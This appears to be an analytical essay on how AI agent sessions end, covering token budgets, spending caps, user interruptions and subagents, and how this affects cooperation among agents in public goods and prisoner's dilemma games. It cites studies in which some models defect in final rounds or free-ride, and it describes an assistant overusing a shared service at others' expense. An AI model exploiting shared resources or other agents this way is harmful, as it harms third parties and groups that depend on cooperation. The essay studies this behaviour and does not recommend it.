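Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers give an agent a token budget for one job. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the model then receives a running countdown. In a worked example, an agent starts with 100,000 tokens, makes three requests and has about 81,000 left. If a round of a public goods game used as many tokens as the average request here, the agent could expect about 13 more rounds.

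This agent knows an upper limit, but backward induction also requires the limit to be common knowledge. The countdown covers one agent's own work, so the others don't automatically see it. This is closest to Salmi's model, in which each partner privately knows their own exit date. In that model, cooperation survives if the dates are independent and becomes harder if the partners probably share one. An operator who gives several agents the same budget, and tells all of them so, therefore makes cooperation harder.

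The end of the countdown is not a certain last round either. The budget is advisory, so the model can run over it, and the user's next message normally starts a new budget. Anthropic offers the countdown for most of its recent models, but not in Claude Code, its coding agent.

A few slightly older models receive similar information about their context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of three models that are told how much space remains after each tool call (an action such as running a command or searching the web).

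Spending caps can stop an agent without warning. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) gives a research agent a cap of ten cents. The agent makes 11 tool calls, spends 12 cents and stops while it is still gathering sources. Avilla then raises the cap to \$5, and the agent resumes where it stopped and finishes at \$1.83. More than nine-tenths of the spending came after the first stop, so even an agent that knew its cap couldn't be sure that reaching it would end the session.

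Other systems make the stop final. Docker, a software company, has a tool for running teams of agents with limits on cost, text and working time. According to Docker's *Budget*, a run that crosses a limit ends with no offer to continue, although a new session starts with a fresh budget. A live display shows the user how much is left. If the agents can't see this, they are playing a game with a fixed end but don't know when it will come.

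All these limits are optional. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code, turns and spending are both unlimited by default. There are no public figures on how many operators set a limit or how often sessions reach one.

### One agent leaves or everyone stops

Even when each agent has a separate budget, the documented systems mostly stop all agents together, so they usually don't produce individual exit, the case in which ALLC can gain. In Docker's tool, agents that list the same budget share it, because otherwise a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents. An operator can give each agent its own budget, but the whole run still stops when the first budget runs out.

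Anthropic's toolkit does much the same with subagents, helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. Their spending counts towards a single cap, and when the total reaches it, the toolkit stops any still running in the background. With a group-wide stop like this, the group never shrinks during play, so ALLD keeps its lead.

A shared budget is a common resource. If four agents share 80,000 text tokens and each uses 1,000 per round, they get 20 rounds. If one of them uses 3,000, all four get only 13. When one agent's behaviour can shorten the session for everyone in this way, ALLC and ALLD can each have the higher total once they are common enough.

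Individual exit is more plausible when one agent fills its context window, since the model then has to stop writing. Compaction, which Anthropic recommends, can avoid this by summarising the earlier part of the conversation so that the agent can continue.

Subagents can also leave one at a time as they finish their tasks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to share. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent. ALLC gains from departures only if the remaining agents divide a benefit of fixed total size, but code that one subagent writes is usually just as useful to the others no matter how many there are.

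Agents working for different owners would have separate budgets and could easily leave at different times. There is no public data on how sessions between such agents end.

### Finished jobs, users and faults

Claude Code keeps working until the model gives an answer that doesn't call a tool, so the agent's own behaviour usually ends the session. This differs from the behaviour-dependent stopping that helps ALLC, in which defection shortens the session. In shared work, contributing may bring the end closer.

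Suppose four agents with $r = 2$ stop as soon as they have contributed 12 tokens in total. Four ALLC agents finish in three rounds and earn 6 tokens each. If one of the four is ALLD instead, the job takes four rounds, and the ALLD agent earns 10 while the others still earn 6. The ALLD agent would have earned only 7.5 in three rounds. This calculation counts a longer session as a gain, which is wrong if the agents' users mainly want the job done quickly.

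Users also stop agents in the middle of their work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code interrupt about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users about 9 per cent, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Baumann and colleagues found an interruption rate of 4.5 per cent across several coding agents.

Work often continues after an interruption, so these figures aren't stopping probabilities. Users interrupted most often to give the agent missing information or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had enough help to go on alone.

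Users therefore respond partly to what the agent does, but mainly to how well it serves them. An assistant that overuses a shared service to finish its user's job faster gives that user no reason to stop it, and the other people it hurts can't close the session.

Faults come closest to random, group-wide stopping, though they sometimes come with a little warning. When the computer running an agent is about to shut down, Anthropic's toolkit can notify the developer's program that work will end after the current turn. The agents would learn that this is their last turn only if the program passed the message on.

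### Whether the chance of stopping stays constant

The theory of random stopping usually assumes a constant chance of another round. Customer-service chats come close to this. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that 24.3 per cent of 4,000 real conversations contained a single message from the user. The median was three messages and the 95th percentile was ten. A constant 24.3 per cent chance of stopping after each message would give a median of three and a 95th percentile of 11.

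In the same study, conversations with simulated customers were longer, with a median of six messages, but none went beyond eight, and a quarter had exactly eight. A developer who tests an agent with these simulated customers uses random stopping with a cap, then deploys the agent without one.

Other conversations vary more in length than a constant chance of stopping would predict. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports a user study of a planning assistant in which conversations had a mean of 4.3 turns, a median of two and a standard deviation of 5.5. With the same mean, a constant chance of stopping would give a median of three and a standard deviation of 3.8. Some people probably had one quick question while others explored at length.

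With such a mixture, a forward-looking agent should consider another round more likely the longer its session has lasted. Suppose half of all sessions continue after each round with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.9, and the agent can't tell which kind it is in. In round one, the chance of another round is 0.7. By round six, the agent is almost certainly in a long session, and the chance has risen to 0.88. Its incentive to contribute therefore grows as the session goes on, whereas it would shrink as a known end approached.

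Pooled data can't show how the chance of ending changes within a single session, and the same problem affects research on when agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the work would take a human. Ord later concluded that the chance of failing falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao proves that the usual success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant chance of failure, can produce the same curves.

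A failed task doesn't always end a session, but the statistical point still applies. If some customer-service conversations tend to be shorter than others, a constant stopping rate in the pooled data means the chance of stopping must rise during at least some of them.

In coding sessions, interruptions are unusually common when the agent finishes planning. The tool call that takes Claude Code out of planning mode makes up 0.1 per cent of all tool calls in *SWE-chat* but 14.7 per cent of the last calls before an interruption. Users apparently read the plan and step in before the agent changes any code. An agent could learn to expect this interruption, and if it ended the session, the agent would have the least reason to contribute just before it.

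Much of the data that could settle these questions is missing. *SWE-chat* receives a developer's session log only when the developer saves the resulting code, so it may omit sessions that users abandoned completely. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it cannot reliably link the separate requests that other companies' agents send to its models.

### Meeting again after the session

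The end of a session matters less if the same agents may meet again and remember what happened. Take the four-player game with $r = 2$ and ten known rounds, and suppose that after every session there is a constant chance $m$ that the same four agents start another. If one of them defects in round ten, it gains 0.5 tokens, but the others then refuse to contribute in all later sessions, which costs it one token per round. Contributing in round ten is worthwhile if

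$$\frac{10\,m}{1-m} \geq 0.5,$$

so a one-in-21 chance of meeting again is enough.

However, a chance of another session has to remain after every session. In Ambrus and Pathak's experiment, people knew that at most one more ten-round game could follow, and few contributed much in round ten.

Deployed agents can carry some information from one session to the next. Anthropic provides a memory tool for this and advises developers to save a project's state so that a new session can recover it quickly. Project notes do not necessarily record who contributed, however. Agents commonly have repeated contact with the same people, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That figure covers people returning to a product, and no usage study measures how often the same group of agents meets again.

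If agents could see which model they were dealing with, they might stop contributing with every copy of a model after one copy defected. The copy that defected would lose nothing if its session was already over, so this threat would restrain it only if it took other copies' earnings into account. ALLC and ALLD agents wouldn't respond to the threat, but their operators might if a bad reputation made a model less useful.

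### Whose payoff counts

A population of ALLC and ALLD agents changes only when operators keep, replace or copy them. What spreads depends on what the operators compare.

In a group of three ALLC agents and one ALLD agent with $r = 2$, each ALLC agent earns 1.5 tokens per round and the ALLD agent earns 2.5, for a total of 7. Four ALLC agents would earn 2 each, or 8 in total. A company that owns all four agents will copy the ALLD agent if it ranks them individually, but will copy the group of ALLC agents if it compares whole groups. If each agent has a different owner who looks only at that agent's earnings, every owner does better with ALLD.

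Spending caps that cover all subagents together suggest that operators often treat a session as one unit. If they also judge the session's results as a whole, ALLC has an advantage in teams with a single owner. The shared online service that Willis and colleagues describe is the opposite case, because each user compares assistants by how well they serve that user.

Operators may also ignore contributions when choosing an agent. Someone who chooses a coding agent for its price and code quality isn't selecting for or against ALLC, unless contributing affects one of those. Many replacements don't result from comparing agents. When a developer releases a new version and retires the old one, a large part of the population can change at once.

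No dataset connects an operator's decision to change models with what the old model earned from a shared resource. Even changes in market share are hard to interpret. Claude Code's share of sessions in *SWE-chat* fell from 85 to 69 per cent between April and September 2026, but the number of code repositories in the dataset rose from 205 to 707. New participants with different preferences could have caused the fall without anyone switching.

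### Five models in a game with a target

The best evidence on selection among fairly recent models comes from calculations based on their measured payoffs. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had models play a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose what they have left with probability $p$. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

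In the linear game, a contributed token always returns $r/n$ to the contributor, whatever the others do. In the threshold game, a contribution is worthless if the pool has already reached the target or can no longer reach it, but it can return far more than the amount contributed if it decides whether the pool reaches the target.

Suppose everyone has contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, so the pool holds 108 and each player has 22 left. If the other five contribute again, a player who also contributes keeps 20 for certain. A player who holds back keeps 22 with probability $1-p$ and otherwise nothing. Contributing gives the higher expected payoff whenever $p$ is above 1/11. A selfish player can therefore have reason to contribute in a round that everyone knows is the last, and the usual argument for unravelling then fails at its first step.

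Contributing from the first round is harder to justify, because players haven't made those contributions yet. Huynh and colleagues prove that players can reach the target in equilibrium only if $p$ is at least 0.5. For any $p$ below 1, nobody contributing is also an equilibrium.

The next table shows how often, in per cent, each model paid nothing in round ten. The first column covers games in which the pool stood at exactly 108. The second covers games in which payments of 2 from the other five players were already enough.

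| Model | Own payment needed | Others' payments enough | Target already reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 13 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 9 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 | 93 | 80 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Qwen3-235B withheld its last payment 93 per cent of the time, whether or not the group needed it. This is a clear end-game effect that the incentives don't explain. Bin Tareaf found that a smaller model from the same family also defected in final rounds, even when it never gained by defecting. When six copies of Qwen3-235B played together, they reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. They would have reached it every time if each had repeated its previous payment.

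GPT-5.6 Luna did respond to the state of the pool, but this caused a different problem. Six copies reached the target in 92 per cent of games when they entered round ten exactly on schedule, but in only 27 per cent when they entered it slightly ahead and each could leave the remaining contributions to the others.

When a group has to reach a target, one agent's shortfall can ruin the result for everyone. In the linear game with $r = 2$ and six players, by contrast, one missing token would reduce each other player's payoff by only a third of a token. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target in the games used for comparison, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, they reached it in 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 did better with a Qwen3-235B agent because they tended to contribute more than they needed to.

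How often Qwen3-235B dropped out in round ten varied widely with the wording of the instructions. When the researchers deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, it contributed much more and its groups did reach the target.

### Selection in a population of six or thirty

Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in groups with every mixture of two models to calculate which model would spread. In their selection process, agents compare payoffs and tend to copy the model that earns more. New models enter rarely enough that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives.

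With six agents, the whole population is one group, and selection favours Qwen3-235B, which contributes the least. Its long-run share is 89 per cent at $p = 0.1$, 66 per cent at $p = 0.5$ and 47 per cent at $p = 0.9$. At the highest risk, $p = 0.9$, the populations that selection produces reach the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for models picked at random.

With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite takes over nearly the whole population at $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$. It contributes exactly its equal share in almost every game against its own copies. At $p = 0.1$, where reaching the target isn't worth the contributions, Qwen3-235B wins in the larger population too.

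The payoffs at $p = 0.9$ show why population size matters. One Qwen3-235B agent in a group with five Gemini agents earns 9.5 units on average, and the Gemini agents earn 9.2. Gemini agents in groups without Qwen3-235B earn 20. A population of six has only one group, so Qwen3-235B is ahead. In a population of 30, while Qwen3-235B is rare, most groups don't include it, so the average Gemini agent is far ahead. Gemini gains the advantage once the population reaches seven agents at $p = 0.9$, or eight at $p = 0.5$.

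In the linear game, a larger population can't reverse ALLD's lead, because an agent always earns more by keeping a token than by contributing it. But in the threshold game, an agent that withholds a payment can lose much more than it saves.

Grok 4.20 most resembles ALLC here. It kept contributing after the pool had reached the target, and it contributed 37 of its 40 units even when there was no risk. Selection almost eliminates it in both populations unless selection is very weak. At $p = 0.9$, a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent among five Grok 4.20 agents earned 30.6 units while they earned 5.8. A different wording reduced Grok 4.20's contributions to about the equal share, so its high contributions aren't a fixed property of the model either.

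The winners stayed the same in at least 93 per cent of resampled datasets, but they depend on which models take part. GPT-5.6 Luna wins the population of six if Qwen3-235B is removed, and wins the larger population at moderate and high risk if Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is removed.

### Tournaments with random stopping

Every game in that study had a known last round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used random stopping in evolutionary tournaments of the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Six of the seven tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each of twelve types. Ten types were scripted strategies, including Tit for Tat and grim trigger but not ALLC or ALLD. The other two were language models from Google and OpenAI.

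In each of five phases, all agents played each other, and types that earned more per move gained copies in the next phase. The language models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round. No match could run past 30 rounds, but even at the lowest probability of ending, only about one in twenty lasted that long.

Three tournaments with the more capable pair of models differed only in that chance:

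| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation, GPT-4o mini | Gemini agents in phase five | GPT-4o mini agents in phase five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 0.5. The first two tournaments are above this threshold and the third is well below it. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour accordingly and was effectively ALLD in the third tournament, where it spread until only one other type was left, a version of Tit for Tat that starts by defecting.

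GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros call its play in that tournament unconditional cooperation, but it defected in five of the six rounds after a partner exploited it. It rarely had a chance to retaliate because three-quarters of the matches ended after one round. When sessions are this short, a reciprocator that starts by cooperating earns almost the same as ALLC, so selection can eliminate it too.

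Random stopping didn't protect cooperation here, even though no agent faced a known last round. The models had information that matches would probably be very short, and the one that acted on it came to make up most of the population.

At a 25 per cent chance of ending, the number of agents of each of the twelve types stayed the same through all five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperation and exploitation, but how they calculate offspring may be part of the reason. They square each type's relative score, multiply it by the number of agents and round to a whole number. A type with two agents gains a third only if it scores about 12 per cent above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13 per cent below. Smaller differences don't change the count, however many phases they last. They also ran each tournament only once, so a final count of three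 agents against two is weak evidence that one model does better than another.
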